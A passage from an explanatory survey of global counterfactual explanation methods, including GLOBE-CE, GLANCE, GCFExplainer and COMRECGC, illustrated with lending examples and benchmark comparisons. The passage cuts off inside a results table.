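Changing one feature at a time also misses some recourse. Suppose a lender requires scores of at least 6 for both income and savings, and RaMiCo pairs a rejected applicant at (2, 2) with an accepted one at (7, 7). Swapping one score gives (7, 2) or (2, 7), which the lender would still reject, so this pair produces no rule. Gagliardi and colleagues accept this limitation because rules that change several features are harder to understand. They argue that several single-feature rules for the same person can still reflect how features interact, but this helps only if at least one single-feature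 swap near that person changed a prediction.

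## How can one change be found that works for many inputs?

Rule-based methods mostly search for conditions that state who should follow which advice. Other methods leave out the conditions and search for the change itself. The simplest version is the fixed action described earlier, x′ = x + d, which adds the same vector to every affected input. In *Unifying Perspectives*, Furman and colleagues find d by minimizing the sum of the 2017 objective over all affected inputs. Some earlier methods looked for a vector that moves one group of data points onto another. Ley and colleagues object that the result then depends on where the data lie and not on where the decision boundary is. Suppose the lender's accepted applicants in the earlier examples average 9 for income and 3 for savings. A, B and C average about 2.7 for each score, so moving their average onto that of the accepted applicants takes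 about 6.7 points of change in total, although adding 5 points of income would be enough to get all three accepted.

The applicant farthest from acceptance determines the length of d, as in the example of applicant D. Because B needs 5 points of income, A has to gain 5 too. A long vector can also overshoot, but this lender never penalises a higher score, so gaining 5 points does A no harm. A less regular classifier might accept an input after 1 point and reject it again after 5, in which case there may be no single length that works for everyone.

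### GLOBE-CE: one direction, individual distances

GLOBE-CE instead uses the earlier formula x′ = x + k · d, in which each input has its own multiplier k. The version that Ley and colleagues tested has four steps:

1. **Sample directions.** Draw many random vectors that all have the same cost.
2. **Keep the best.** Add each vector to every affected input and keep the one with the highest coverage. If the user wants several directions, keep adding the one that covers the most inputs not yet covered.
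3. **Scale.** Multiply each kept vector by about 1,000 values of k, starting from 0, and record the predictions and costs.
4. **Report the minimum.** For each input, return the smallest k that changes the prediction.

In the experiments, each random vector had a size of 2 units and k went up to 5, so the largest possible change was 10 units, the full range of one numerical feature. Anyone who needed a larger change counted as having no recourse. Other settings control how many features a random vector changes and how unevenly it spreads the change among them.

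Step 3 tests the whole range of k, so the method doesn't require the classifier to keep accepting an input once it has crossed the boundary. It needs only predictions from the classifier.

The sampling cost matters more than it may seem to. Suppose the random sample for A, B and C contains only three directions.

| Direction | Coverage at cost 2 | Coverage at cost 5 | Average cost after scaling |
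|---|---|---|---|
| Income only | 33% | 100% | 3.33 |
| Savings only | 33% | 100% | 3.33 |
| Equal amounts of both | 67% | 67% | 4 |

With a sampling cost of 2, the algorithm keeps the direction that raises income and savings equally, because it gets both A and B accepted. After scaling, this direction has the highest cost of the three, since C has to gain 4 points on each score. With a sampling cost of 5, the algorithm keeps the income or savings direction instead. Ley and colleagues argue that a fixed sampling cost is more intuitive than the weights in AReS. Users still have to choose it, though, and their choice can change which direction the algorithm keeps.

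With a sampling cost of 4, each direction covers two of the three applicants. If the algorithm first keeps income, which covers A and C, it then adds savings to cover B. Together, the two directions have an average cost of 2, the same as the local counterfactuals. Ley and colleagues used up to three directions and found that using more than one sometimes made little difference.

Ley and colleagues also tried alternatives to plain random sampling for finding directions. For neural networks, they used gradient descent on the average prediction for all affected inputs. This gave slightly better results on the home equity data, where every feature is numerical, but not on the mostly categorical German credit data. For boosted trees, they sampled important features more often, which helped on the credit card data. Multiplying a direction by a larger k than necessary would move people further past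 the boundary, which could protect them if the lender later retrains the classifier and the boundary shifts slightly.

### When one direction is enough

A single direction is guaranteed to be the best for everyone only if the decision boundary is flat. Ley and colleagues derive this direction for a linear classifier that accepts x when the score s(x) = w · x + b is at least 0. Let C be a diagonal matrix with the difficulty of changing each feature, and measure cost as straight-line distance after multiplying by C. The cheapest change for a rejected input is then

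−s(x) · C⁻²w / ‖C⁻¹w‖²

Only s(x) depends on the person. It sets the length of the change, while C⁻²w gives everyone the same direction.

The rival lender from the earlier example accepts anyone for whom twice the income score plus the savings score is at least 13. A falls short by 2, B by 6 and C by 7. If both scores are equally hard to change, the easiest changes in income and savings are (0.8, 0.4) for A, (2.4, 1.2) for B and (2.8, 1.4) for C. Each raises the income score twice as much as the savings score. If savings were twice as hard to change, the ratio would be eight to one.

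The original lender's boundary has a corner, so no single direction is best for both A and B.

### What it means to add a vector to a category

Adding a number to a category, such as job status, is harder to interpret than adding 5 to an income score. Programs often store a category as a one-hot encoding, a list with a 1 for the value that applies and a 0 for every other value. Adding a vector to this list produces numbers that are neither 0 nor 1, so GLOBE-CE takes the value with the largest number as the new category.

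Ley and colleagues prove that this always amounts to a set of if-then rules that all lead to the same value. Suppose a person's current value is i, and m is the value with the largest entry in d. After the addition, the person's own entry is 1 + k·dᵢ, and every other entry j is k·dⱼ. Among those others, m's entry is the largest, so m is the only value the person can switch to. The switch happens when

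k·dₘ > 1 + k·dᵢ, or equivalently k > 1 / (dₘ − dᵢ)

Their worked example uses d = (0, −1, 1, ½) for a feature with four values. Suppose the values are the job statuses below.

| Current status | Entry in d | Switches to "employed" when |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployed | 0 | k > 1 |
| Student | −1 | k > ½ |
| Employed | 1 | Already employed |
| Self-employed | ½ | k > 2 |

A self-employed person starts with (0, 0, 0, 1). With k = 1, the list becomes (0, −1, 1, 1.5), and the fourth entry is still the largest, so the person stays "self-employed". With k = 3, it becomes (0, −3, 3, 2.5), and the third entry is now the largest, so the person switches to "employed".

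When k is above ½, the rule is "if student, then employed". Above 1, it also applies to the unemployed, and above 2 it applies to everyone who isn't already employed. Ley and colleagues prove in a second theorem that increasing k never removes a rule or changes its result, so they can describe a scaled direction as a growing list of rules.

The theorems also show that one direction can't express the advice that unemployed people find part-time work and part-time workers go full-time, because everyone whose employment status changes has to end up with the same status. AReS could represent this advice with two rules.

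Categorical features also complicate the relationship between k and cost. For numerical features, doubling k doubles the cost. But the employment feature adds no cost for a person who is already employed, however large k is, so someone with a large k can have a lower cost than someone with a small one.

### Reading a cumulative rules chart

Ley and colleagues call the resulting list a cumulative rules chart. The chart below covers the categorical features of the German credit data, with numbered labels for their possible values. Each successive row corresponds to a larger k, and all the rules above it still apply.

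| Rule added | Total coverage | Newly covered | Overall average cost | Average cost for the newly covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone with account status F2 moves to F4 | 33.5% | 33.5% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Anyone with account status F3 moves to F4 | 36.0% | 2.5% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Anyone with account status F1 moves to F4 | 81.2% | 45.2% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Anyone with telephone status F2 moves to F1 | 83.7% | 2.5% | 1.02 | 1.80 |
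| Anyone whose employment isn't F4 moves to F4 | 93.9% | 10.2% | 1.12 | 1.95 |

The first rule is enough for 33.5% of affected applicants, and all five together are enough for 93.9%, leaving 6.1% still rejected. Each change of category adds 1 to the cost, so the costs are also the average number of features that people change. People covered by the last row change almost two features on average.

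The rows are ordered by the thresholds for k, not by how many people each rule helps, so a rule that helps 2.5% of applicants comes before one that helps 45.2%. Ley and colleagues suggest that reordering the rows might improve the chart. They chose five equally spaced thresholds from the full list. Finding the best five is NP-hard in general, but the list of thresholds is much shorter than the list of candidate rules in AReS.

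The rules in a chart are also cumulative. An applicant who needs the employment rule has a k large enough to trigger the account and telephone rules too, even if changing employment alone would have worked. The cost in the last row may therefore include changes that some of these applicants didn't need.

The chart describes the classifier and isn't necessarily good advice. If the labels follow the dataset's codes, F4 for account status means having no checking account, and F1 for telephone means having no telephone. An applicant would learn little from either rule about becoming a better borrower, but a developer might want to know why the classifier favours them.

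### GLANCE: merging groups that need similar changes

GLANCE returns a few fixed actions instead of a direction so that each action has a definite end point. It first generates many candidate actions, then reduces them to the number s that the user asked for.

In the first phase, Kavouras and colleagues divide the affected inputs into many small clusters with a standard method such as k-means, which groups inputs with similar features. They then compute each cluster's centroid, the average of its members, and generate several different counterfactual actions for it. Any method that produces diverse local counterfactuals can do this. The approach assumes that inputs with very similar features have similar positions relative to the decision boundary, so an action that works for the centroid should work for many of them.

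In the second phase, GLANCE repeatedly merges the two clusters with the smallest value of

distance between centroids + distance between average actions

When GLANCE merges two clusters, it combines their candidate actions. It stops merging when s clusters remain, and from each it keeps the action that works for the largest share of the cluster's members. Everyone can then use any of the s actions, including one from another cluster.

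Suppose the user wants two actions in total for applicants A, B and C, and each applicant starts as a separate cluster. Suppose also that GLANCE has generated one candidate for each applicant: +1 income for A, +1 savings for B and +4 income for C.

| Possible merger | Distance in features | Distance between actions | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| A and C | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| B and C | 4 | 5 | 9 |

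C is equally close to A and B when only features are compared. If C merges with B, neither +1 savings nor +4 income works for both of them, so the final summary covers only two of the three applicants. The distance between actions breaks the tie, so C merges with A. GLANCE then keeps +4 income for A and C and +1 savings for B. All three are then accepted, at an average cost of 3.

Generating several candidates per cluster also helps. If GLANCE had found both +4 income and +4 savings for C, C could have merged with either applicant and shared an action with that applicant.

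### Why clustering on features alone fails

Similar people can need different changes if the decision boundary bends near them. A large cluster based only on features may include people whose best actions point in quite different directions. A single action for the whole cluster then has to be large to work for nearly everyone, while a small one will work for few of them. Conversely, people with very different features can use the same action.

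Kanamori and colleagues raised this objection to clustering in their paper on counterfactual explanation trees. Kavouras and colleagues agree that it applies to a few large clusters based on features, but argue that clustering works if it starts with small clusters and takes actions into account when merging them.

Small initial clusters matter because a centroid can misrepresent its members. If A and B started in one cluster, their centroid would be (3, 3). Adding 3 points of income would get the centroid and A accepted, but not B. A centroid can even be accepted when every member is rejected. If a lender requires at least 6 on both scores, it rejects applicants at (10, 5) and (5, 10), but it would accept their average, (7.5, 7.5).

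The merging criterion also depends on the scale of its two distances. If centroids are typically ten times as far apart as actions, nearly every merger depends on the features, and the method becomes more like the clustering it was meant to improve on. Averaging a cluster's actions also loses information. The average of +4 income and +4 savings is +2 points of each, which wouldn't get C accepted. Kavouras and colleagues mention an alternative, the Wasserstein distance, which compares whole sets of actions, but they use averages because these are faster to compute.

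GLANCE saves time by searching for counterfactuals only for the centroids. With 10,000 affected applicants, 100 clusters and 10 actions per cluster, it would generate 1,000 actions, whereas finding even one local counterfactual per person would take 10,000 searches. It then tests these candidates on the applicants without comparing all possible sets of four. However, the resulting set may not be the best. For A, B and C, the best pair described earlier includes adding a point to both scores, which wasn't among the candidates.

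The 2024 version of *GLANCE* also includes a tree-based variant, T-GLANCE, for users who want to know which group each action is for. It starts with all affected inputs in one group and finds the most effective action for them. It then tries splitting the group by features the user has approved, such as age or sex, and finds a new action for each part. It is meant to choose the split that raises effectiveness the most, but the printed formula subtracts the effectiveness after the split from the effectiveness before it, which would favour the opposite. It stops when no allowed split helps or the tree reaches the user's limit on leaves.

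### One objective for every level

GLANCE forms groups and generates actions in separate steps. Furman and colleagues argue that such methods are inefficient and sensitive to the settings of the clustering. They instead adjust the groups, the shared vectors and the individual distances all at once by gradient descent. The counterfactual for input n is

x′ₙ = xₙ + exp(kₙ) · (pₙ₁d₁ + pₙ₂d₂ + … + pₙKd_K)

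where d₁ to d_K are the shared vectors and pₙⱼ is the degree to which input n belongs to group j. The exponential keeps the multiplier positive, so nobody moves backwards along a vector.

Ideally, each input would belong to exactly one group, with one p equal to 1 and the rest 0. Gradient descent can't make this all-or-nothing choice directly, because it works by small adjustments. The method therefore computes the p values from adjustable scores using sparsemax, a function whose outputs add up to 1 and can be exactly 0. For example, it turns the scores (2, 0.5, 0) into (1, 0, 0). The more common softmax function would give about (0.74, 0.16, 0.10), so the input would move along a mixture of all three vectors. Sparsemax can also return a mixture when the scores are close, and the objective penalises such mixtures.

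The full objective adds up six terms.

| Term | What it does | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Keeps counterfactuals close to the original inputs | 1 |
| Validity | Penalises inputs that don't get the desired prediction | 100,000 |
| Plausibility | Penalises counterfactuals where real data are scarce | 10,000 |
| Assignment | Penalises inputs that belong to several groups | 10,000 |
| Number of groups | Penalises spreading inputs over many groups | 10,000 |
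| Diversity | Penalises vectors that point in similar directions | 10 |

The validity penalty falls to zero once the desired class is more probable than any other class by a small margin. A standard classification loss would keep pushing towards 100% confidence, which would move counterfactuals further than necessary.

The penalty for the number of groups is the entropy of the group sizes, divided by its largest possible value. With four available vectors, the penalty is 1 if each is used for a quarter of the inputs, 0.5 if two are each used for half, and 0 if one is used for all of them. Users who want fewer groups can raise the penalty's weight.

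The diversity term uses a determinant, as DiCE does. For two vectors of length 1, the determinant is 0 when they are parallel and 1 when they are perpendicular. But it is also 0 when there are more vectors than features, whatever their directions. The method starts with one vector per input, so the term as written can have almost no effect until few enough vectors remain in the calculation.

### From global to local

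Changing the number of vectors and the freedom of the multipliers produces each kind of explanation.

| Explanation | Shared vectors | Multipliers |
|---|---|---|
| Global, fixed action | One | All equal to 1 |
| Global, one direction | One | Individual |
| Group | More than one, but fewer than the inputs | Individual |
| Local | One per input | All equal to 1 |

With one vector and a separate multiplier for each input, the formula is the same as GLOBE-CE's. With one vector per input, the grouping terms drop out and the method reduces to PPCEF, the plausibility method for single inputs. Between these extremes, the search starts with one vector per input, and the penalties then gather the inputs into fewer groups. When Furman and colleagues turned images of the handwritten digit 9 into 0s, the method found three groups, one of which needed large changes to the image and another much smaller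 ones.

The plausibility term is PPCEF's density penalty, summed over all inputs. A local counterfactual can move in any direction to reach a region where real data are common, but an input with a shared vector can vary only how far it moves along one line, which may not pass through such a region. This may be why shared vectors moved many inputs to implausible places in the comparison described earlier.

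Furman and colleagues also tested the terms separately. With only the validity term, every counterfactual changed the prediction, but the counterfactuals were distant and implausible. With only the plausibility term, the counterfactuals stayed close to the original inputs, but few changed the prediction. With both terms, every counterfactual changed the prediction, and the counterfactuals were closer and more plausible than with the validity term alone. Adding the terms that limit the number of groups reduced plausibility slightly.

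Users can also fix some features or allow them to move in only one direction, and the method cancels any step that would break these restrictions. In the home equity example, the number of accounts in good standing could only rise, and the share of revolving credit in use could only fall. However, if the search goes too far in raising a feature that can only rise, it may be unable to lower it again.

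The method works only with differentiable classifiers, whose output changes smoothly enough for the search to follow its slope. The output of the lender in the examples jumps from rejection to acceptance at a score of 6, so the method can't explain it. Nor can it explain boosted trees, which GLOBE-CE and GLANCE both can. It also doesn't support categorical features, such as job and account status in the German credit data. Furman and colleagues reply that many modern classifiers are differentiable or can be adapted, but this doesn't help an auditor who has to explain a tree-based model that a bank already uses.

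## How can a few example inputs stand for many counterfactuals?

A rule about savings requires a savings column, and a shared vector requires every input to have the same features. Molecules meet neither requirement because one may have ten atoms and another forty, and no atom in the first corresponds to a particular atom in the second. But a chemist can compare a rejected molecule with an accepted one, so a few accepted molecules can serve as the summary.

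Huang and colleagues' method, GCFExplainer, chooses such examples to explain graph neural networks, which classify a graph by passing information between connected nodes. The user sets the number of examples and the threshold θ, which again limits the number of edits relative to the combined size of the two graphs.

### How GCFExplainer searches

The examples don't have to be real molecules. The accepted molecules in a dataset may all be too far from the rejected ones, so GCFExplainer makes new graphs by editing the rejected ones. Imagine a map of every possible graph, with a link between any two that are one edit apart. The map is far too large to search completely, but only the areas around the rejected graphs matter. GCFExplainer explores them with a random walk:

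1. **Start** at a random rejected graph.
2. **Move** to a graph one edit away. The chance of choosing graph v is proportional to its importance multiplied by the number of earlier visits to it.
3. **Jump back** to a rejected graph with a probability of 10% at each step, favouring those that few candidates cover so far.
4. **Stop** after 50,000 steps and keep the accepted graphs with the most visits as candidates.
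5. **Choose** the final examples greedily, by how much coverage each one adds.

The importance of v is

p(v) · (α · coverage of v alone + (1 − α) · coverage that v would add)

where p(v) is the classifier's probability that v belongs to the desired class, and α sets the balance between the two kinds of coverage. Counting visits makes popular graphs more popular, so a few heavily visited graphs come to represent each area of the map. Without this, the candidates might include many near-duplicates.

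The greedy step has the 63% guarantee described earlier, but only relative to the best choice among the candidates the walk finds, and nothing guarantees that those candidates are good. Exact edit distance is NP-hard to compute, so GCFExplainer estimates it with a neural network, and the coverage figures depend on those estimates.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on three collections of molecules and one of proteins, each containing 1,113 to 4,308 graphs. The classifiers predicted whether a molecule was active against cancer (NCI1), mutagenic (Mutagenicity) or active against HIV (AIDS), and whether a protein was an enzyme (Proteins). Because there was no earlier global method to compare with, they applied the same greedy selection to the output of two local explainers, RCExplainer and CFF, and to the accepted graphs already in each dataset. The table shows the coverage of ten examples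 with θ = 0.1.

| Dataset | Real accepted graphs | RCExplainer | CFF | GCFExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCI1 | 16.5% | 15.2% | 17.6% | 27.9% |
| Mutagenicity | 29.0% | 32.0% | 30.4% | 37.1% |
| AIDS | 0.4% | 9.0% | 3.4% | 14.7% |
| Proteins | 8.5% | 8.7% | 3.8% | 10.9% |

GCFExplainer had the highest coverage on every dataset, but its ten examples left 63% to 89% of the rejected graphs uncovered. Some of its advantage may come from the wider range of edits it can make, because the two local explainers can only remove edges. Removing the importance score reduced coverage to 13.3% on NCI1 and 4.5% on AIDS, whereas removing the visit counts or the preference for poorly covered graphs reduced it by less than 4 percentage points on every dataset.

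### What a reader can infer from an example

An example shows an input that would be accepted, but not which of its differences from a rejected input matter. Suppose the summary for applicants A, B and C consists of accepted applicants at (6, 2) and (2, 6). A, at (5, 1), is closer to (6, 2), which has one more point of income and one more of savings. Only the extra income matters, but A can't tell that from the example.

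Several examples can also suggest the wrong rule. The scores in both of these examples add up to 8, while the rejected applicants' scores add up to 6, 6 and 4. A reader could reasonably conclude that the lender wants a total of at least 7 or 8, but the lender would reject an applicant with scores of (4, 4).

Huang and colleagues' main case study has the same weakness. The classifier labels four molecules as inactive against HIV. In each, a carbon atom bonded to oxygen is also bonded to two other carbons, which makes the molecule a ketone or an ether. The example that covers all four contains an aldehyde group instead, where that carbon is bonded to only one other carbon. Huang and colleagues conclude that the aldehyde is the key, citing evidence that aldehydes can block an enzyme HIV needs. This makes the conclusion chemically plausible, but it doesn't show that the aldehyde changed the classifier's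 prediction. The example is up to four edits away from the original molecules, and any of those edits could have changed the prediction. A reader with access to the classifier could find out which ones did by undoing them one at a time.

The case study also shows that a counterfactual shared between inputs can be much further from some of them than one made for each input. The local explainers' counterfactuals were only two edits from the molecules they were made for, but more than five from other molecules with a similar structure.

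### How the threshold sets the coverage

With the examples at (6, 2) and (2, 6), A and B are each 2 points from the nearest example and C is 4 points away. The same summary therefore has 0% coverage with a threshold of 1 point, 67% with 2 points and 100% with 4 points.

For graphs, a given threshold also allows more edits as the graphs get larger. The average molecule in the Mutagenicity data has about 30 atoms and 31 bonds, so θ = 0.1 allows roughly 12 edits between two molecules of that size. It allows about 6 between two average molecules in the AIDS data, and only one between formaldehyde and formic acid. Twelve edits can be a substantial change, since removing a nitro group (a nitrogen atom and two oxygen atoms) takes about six, one for each of its three atoms and three bonds.

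GCFExplainer outperformed the other methods at every threshold Huang and colleagues tried, so its ranking is more informative than a figure such as 37%, which would change with a different threshold.

### Generating examples with a learned model

A random walk can produce molecules that can't exist. *GCFX* (Hu and Liu, 2026) shows examples from GCFExplainer in which fluorine has four bonds and carbon has six. Huang and colleagues had pointed out that users can exclude such graphs from the map, but users have to add that constraint themselves.

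GCFX instead trains a neural network to generate counterfactuals that resemble real data. One encoder takes a graph with its original class, and another takes the same graph with the desired class. The network replaces its description of each node with the closest of 1,024 learned local patterns, and a decoder builds a graph from the result. During training, the network learns to reproduce the original graph and to produce a similar one that the classifier accepts. GCFX then generates several candidates for each rejected graph and chooses the summary greedily.

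Hu and Liu compared summaries of 50 examples on three molecule datasets and summaries of 20 examples on an artificial dataset. The BBBP dataset covers whether a compound can pass from the blood into the brain. Each entry shows coverage, then the typical distance from a rejected graph to its nearest example.

| Dataset | GCFExplainer | GCFX |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 33.2%, 0.13 | 41.3%, 0.11 |
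| Mutagenicity | 53.3%, 0.15 | 59.8%, 0.19 |
| AIDS | 27.3%, 0.17 | 31.9%, 0.21 |
| BBBP | 28.8%, 0.16 | 29.9%, 0.18 |

GCFX had higher coverage on all four datasets, but on the three real ones its examples were typically farther from the inputs. Both can happen because coverage measures only whether an input is within a threshold distance of an example. GCFX may bring more graphs just inside the threshold while leaving the rest farther out. Hu and Liu don't state the threshold they used, so it is hard to tell how strict the coverage criterion was. The gain on BBBP is only about one percentage point, and they give no measure of variation between runs.

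Hu and Liu also say that GCFX needs very few queries to the classifier, but they don't report a count. It could plausibly need fewer than GCFExplainer, which has to score the neighbouring graphs at each step of its walk. However, GCFX also queries the classifier throughout its 400 training passes through the data. The clearest improvement is that the molecules Hu and Liu show are chemically possible, though they don't report how often GCFX produces such molecules.

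### Sharing a change between graphs

Two inputs can be close to the same example and still need different changes. To reach (6, 2), A needs one more point on each score, while C needs only 4 more points of income. Fournier and Medya (2025) raise this objection to GCFExplainer in *COMRECGC* and look for "common recourse", a small set of changes that many graphs can share.

Graphs have no common features, so a neural network makes changes to them comparable by placing each graph at a point in a 64-dimensional space, where distances approximate edit distances. The change from a rejected graph to its counterfactual is an arrow between their two points. Two changes count as common if both arrows are within a tolerance Δ of the same central arrow.

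COMRECGC runs five random walks at once, each starting from a different rejected graph. At every step, one walk leads by moving towards graphs that the classifier is likely to accept. The others make the edits that bring their overall change closest to the leader's. The method then groups similar overall changes and greedily selects the groups that cover the most graphs. One change it found in the Mutagenicity data was to remove a nitro group, which a chemist can understand without comparing whole molecules.

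With 100 shared changes, COMRECGC covered 51.8% of the rejected graphs in that dataset. Grouping the changes implied by GCFExplainer's counterfactuals covered only 20.6%, so coordinating the walks helps to find shared changes. With ten explanations of each kind, the two forms of summary were much closer.

| Dataset | Ten examples (GCFExplainer) | Ten shared changes (COMRECGC) |
|---|---|---|
| NCI1 | 27.9% | 26.1% |
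| Mutagenicity | 37.1% | 39.4% |
| AIDS | 14.7% | 15.2% |
| Proteins | 10.9% | 18.0% |

The large difference on Proteins may be partly due to the thresholds. Fournier and Medya set θ to 0.15 for this dataset, while the GCFExplainer figure matches the one Huang and colleagues obtained with 0.1.

The tolerance Δ has an even stronger effect. On the Mutagenicity data, doubling it from 0.02 to 0.04 raised the coverage of 100 shared changes from 51.8% to 90.0%. But a looser tolerance makes the shared change a less accurate description of what each graph needs. For the lender's applicants, with a tolerance of 1.5 points, "raise income by 2.5" would count as covering both A's change of 1 point and C's change of 4, although it wouldn't get C accepted.

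GCSGNN, from *Towards Global Counterfactual-Based Self-Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, does test the shared change. It represents each graph as a list of numbers, replaces a few of those numbers with shared values, turns the result back into a graph and runs the classifier on it. In one experiment, it turned images of the digit 0 into 1s using three shared edits. It added a vertical stroke to the middle of wide zeros and faded the loop, and it removed almost all of the loop from narrow ones.

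GCSGNN covered 80% of the rejected graphs on AIDS and nearly 100% on MUTAG, another molecule dataset, compared with 3% and 35% for GCFExplainer. Its changes were also 2.0 and 1.6 times as large as GCFExplainer's. The comparison is hard to interpret because the paper's definition of coverage has no distance threshold. Without one, GCFExplainer's examples should cover everything, so its low scores must come from some other restriction that the paper doesn't explain. GCSGNN also trains the classifier and the explanations together, and its coverage fell sharply when it added the explanations afterwards, so it is of little use for explaining an existing classifier.

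### Group-CF: shared values for similar cases

With tabular data, a counterfactual can copy just the few values that matter from an example. Warren and colleagues developed Group-CF to do this after dairy farmers tried software that predicts mastitis, an udder infection. The farmers often saw predictions for several similar cows at once. Separate counterfactuals might give 19 as the cell count at which one cow would stay healthy and 74 for another. The farmers said they would learn more about patterns of illness in the herd from a single value for all the cows, such as 54.

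Group-CF starts with an input and its nearest neighbours that have the same prediction, five cases in all in the original study. It then takes four steps:

1. **Find the features.** Generate a counterfactual for each case with DiCE and note which features change most often.
2. **Sample values.** Take values for those features from real cases in the desired class, preferably typical ones.
3. **Substitute.** Copy each set of values into all five cases.
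4. **Select.** Keep the set that changes the most predictions.

In Warren and colleagues' illustration, Tom, Mary and Joe work 43, 40 and 22 hours a week, and the classifier predicts that each earns less than $50,000. Their separate counterfactuals change those hours to 50, 62 and 45, while the group counterfactual changes all three to 50. Like an AReS rule, the group counterfactual sets a target value instead of an amount to add.

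The shared value requires a smaller change from Mary than her own counterfactual did, because DiCE looks for varied counterfactuals and not only the closest ones. This may also explain why, across 40 cases, the group counterfactuals were not significantly farther from the original inputs than DiCE's. But these cases were all close to the decision boundary, and Warren and colleagues used only groups for which Group-CF had found a good shared counterfactual.

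### Optimisation models for groups

Group-CF picks its features by a vote among local counterfactuals, so it may miss a smaller set of features that would work for everyone. Carrizosa, Ramírez-Ayerbe and Romero Morales (2023), in *Generating Collective Counterfactual Explanations in Score-Based Classification via Mathematical Optimization*, search for that set directly. Each input keeps its own counterfactual, but the program chooses them all together to minimise

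sum of squared distances + λ₁ · (feature changes, counted for each input) + λ₂ · (features that change for at least one input)

If λ₂ is zero and nothing else links the inputs, the joint problem splits into a separate local problem for each input. A larger λ₂ favours counterfactuals that use the same few features.

Carrizosa and colleagues tested this on ten areas of Boston where the classifiers predicted below-median house prices. With a random forest, the separate counterfactuals changed seven features in total, while the collective ones changed three: air pollution, the share of older homes and the share of residents labelled "lower status" in the data. With logistic regression, the total fell from five to four. No resident could act on these features, but an analyst can see which ones are enough to change all ten predictions.

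The user can also require counterfactuals for only part of the group. When Carrizosa and colleagues asked for 95% of the areas with low predicted prices, the program left out 14 that would have been especially hard to change. It left out the same 14 with two very different values of λ₂, which suggests they really are unusual. An exact solver handled all these problems, though larger datasets or more complex classifiers may need faster methods.

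These counterfactuals share features but not values, so they don't shorten the summary the way a list of examples does. *One-for-many Counterfactual Explanations by Column Generation* (Lodi and Ramírez-Ayerbe, 2024) instead assigns one counterfactual to each subgroup and looks for the smallest number that explains every input. GCFExplainer, by contrast, fixes the number and maximises coverage. Lodi and Ramírez-Ayerbe also limit how many features can change across each subgroup, which prevents a few distant counterfactuals from covering every input.

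Many group methods also have to run again when someone new joins the group. *Optimal transport group counterfactual explanations* (2026) instead learns a function that maps any member of the group to a counterfactual while keeping the total transport cost low, so a new applicant can get a counterfactual without another search. GCFExplainer's lists already allow something similar, since a user can match a new graph to its nearest listed example, but that example may be beyond the distance threshold.

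## What do the benchmarks show?

On standard datasets, a few shared actions or a single shared direction can usually change the prediction for most affected inputs, and often for nearly all. Published ratings of individual methods are much less consistent. For example, with a neural network trained on COMPAS, AReS scored 99% in its own paper and 51% in a later test.

### The usual datasets and classifiers

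Most tests of global methods use the same five datasets. The table gives their sizes and the accuracy of the classifiers that Kavouras and colleagues trained on them. The last column gives the accuracy of always guessing the more common class.

| Dataset | What the classifier predicts | People | Categorical, numerical features | Accuracy | Always guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Whether a defendant will reoffend | 6,172 | 4, 2 | 67–68% | 55% |
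| German Credit | Whether an applicant is a good credit risk | 1,000 | 17, 3 | 71–77% | 70% |
| Default Credit | Whether a credit card customer will default | 30,000 | 9, 14 | 81–82% | 78% |
| HELOC | Whether a home equity borrower is a good credit risk | 9,871 | 0, 23 | 71–73% | 53% |
| Adult | Whether someone earns over $50,000 | 30,161 | 8, 5 | 79–87% | 76% |

Researchers usually train three types of classifier on each dataset: a neural network, boosted trees and logistic regression. Some of these classifiers have learned very little. The neural network for German Credit, for example, was right 71.3% of the time, barely better than labelling every applicant a good risk. A counterfactual for such a classifier can be valid and still give almost no information about creditworthiness.

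The data can also favour one type of method. Ley and colleagues note that most HELOC features are monotonic, meaning that raising a feature's value pushes the prediction the same way for everyone. This suits GLOBE-CE, which changes everyone's features in the same direction.

*CARLA* (Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues, 2021), the first widely used benchmark, covered only local methods. It ran 11 of them on Adult, COMPAS and the lending dataset Give Me Some Credit, with a neural network and logistic regression. Results for the same method could vary widely with the classifier. On Adult, the 2017 method of Wachter and colleagues always succeeded with logistic regression and took 0.03 seconds per person. With the neural network, it succeeded for half of the people and took 15.7 seconds. CARLA is now mainly of historical interest, but it made running competing methods through the same software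 normal.

### GLOBE-CE against AReS

Ley and colleagues tested GLOBE-CE, AReS and their own faster version of AReS on every dataset in the table except Adult, using all three types of classifier. They trained each classifier on 80% of the data and asked for one summary for all affected people, without dividing them into subgroups. They considered runs longer than about three hours impractical. Each cell below gives the coverage, average cost and computing time for the neural networks.

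| Dataset | AReS | Fast AReS | GLOBE-CE, one direction | GLOBE-CE, three directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 51%, 2.31, 101 s | 64%, 1.45, 32 s | 66%, 1.53, 7 s | 70%, 1.46, 9 s |
| German Credit | 73%, 1.6, 2,712 s | 72%, 1.43, 13 s | 85%, 1.2, 2 s | 90%, 1.1, 3 s |
| Default Credit | 7%, 1.0, 7,984 s | 99.8%, 4.2, 37 s | 98.5%, 1.3, 4 s | 100%, 1.1, 8 s |
| HELOC | 5%, 1.0, 9,999 s | 52%, 5.5, 109 s | 93%, 4.3, 5 s | 95%, 3.8, 5 s |

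GLOBE-CE with three directions had higher coverage than Fast AReS in all 12 combinations of dataset and classifier, and a lower or equal average cost in ten. In one of the two exceptions, boosted trees on HELOC, Fast AReS had the lower cost (2.1 versus 2.4) but covered 28% of people, compared with 80% for GLOBE-CE. The original AReS reached the time limit in five of the 12 combinations, all on the two datasets with the most numerical features.

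GLOBE-CE's speed advantage over AReS is too large to be explained by differences in programming, even though Ley and colleagues wrote the version of AReS they tested. Small differences in coverage are less reliable, because each result comes from a single split of the data. On German Credit with boosted trees, one direction covered 95% of people and three directions covered 83%. Keeping the first direction and adding two more can't reduce coverage, so the two runs probably used different random directions. When Kavouras and colleagues later ran GLOBE-CE on five splits of German Credit with logistic regression, its coverage had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

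GLOBE-CE and AReS were scored on the same people used to build their summaries. Ley and colleagues repeated the test on people who had not been used to build them and found little change, with GLOBE-CE holding up slightly better than AReS.

### GLANCE against five competitors

Kavouras and colleagues compared GLANCE with Fast AReS, counterfactual explanation trees, Group-CF and two settings of GLOBE-CE. They used all five datasets, three types of classifier and five splits of the data, with a limit of four actions. This should have given 75 comparisons, but the counterfactual explanation trees had not finished on Adult after 20 hours, which left 72.

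| Competitor | GLANCE dominates | GLANCE is dominated | Neither |
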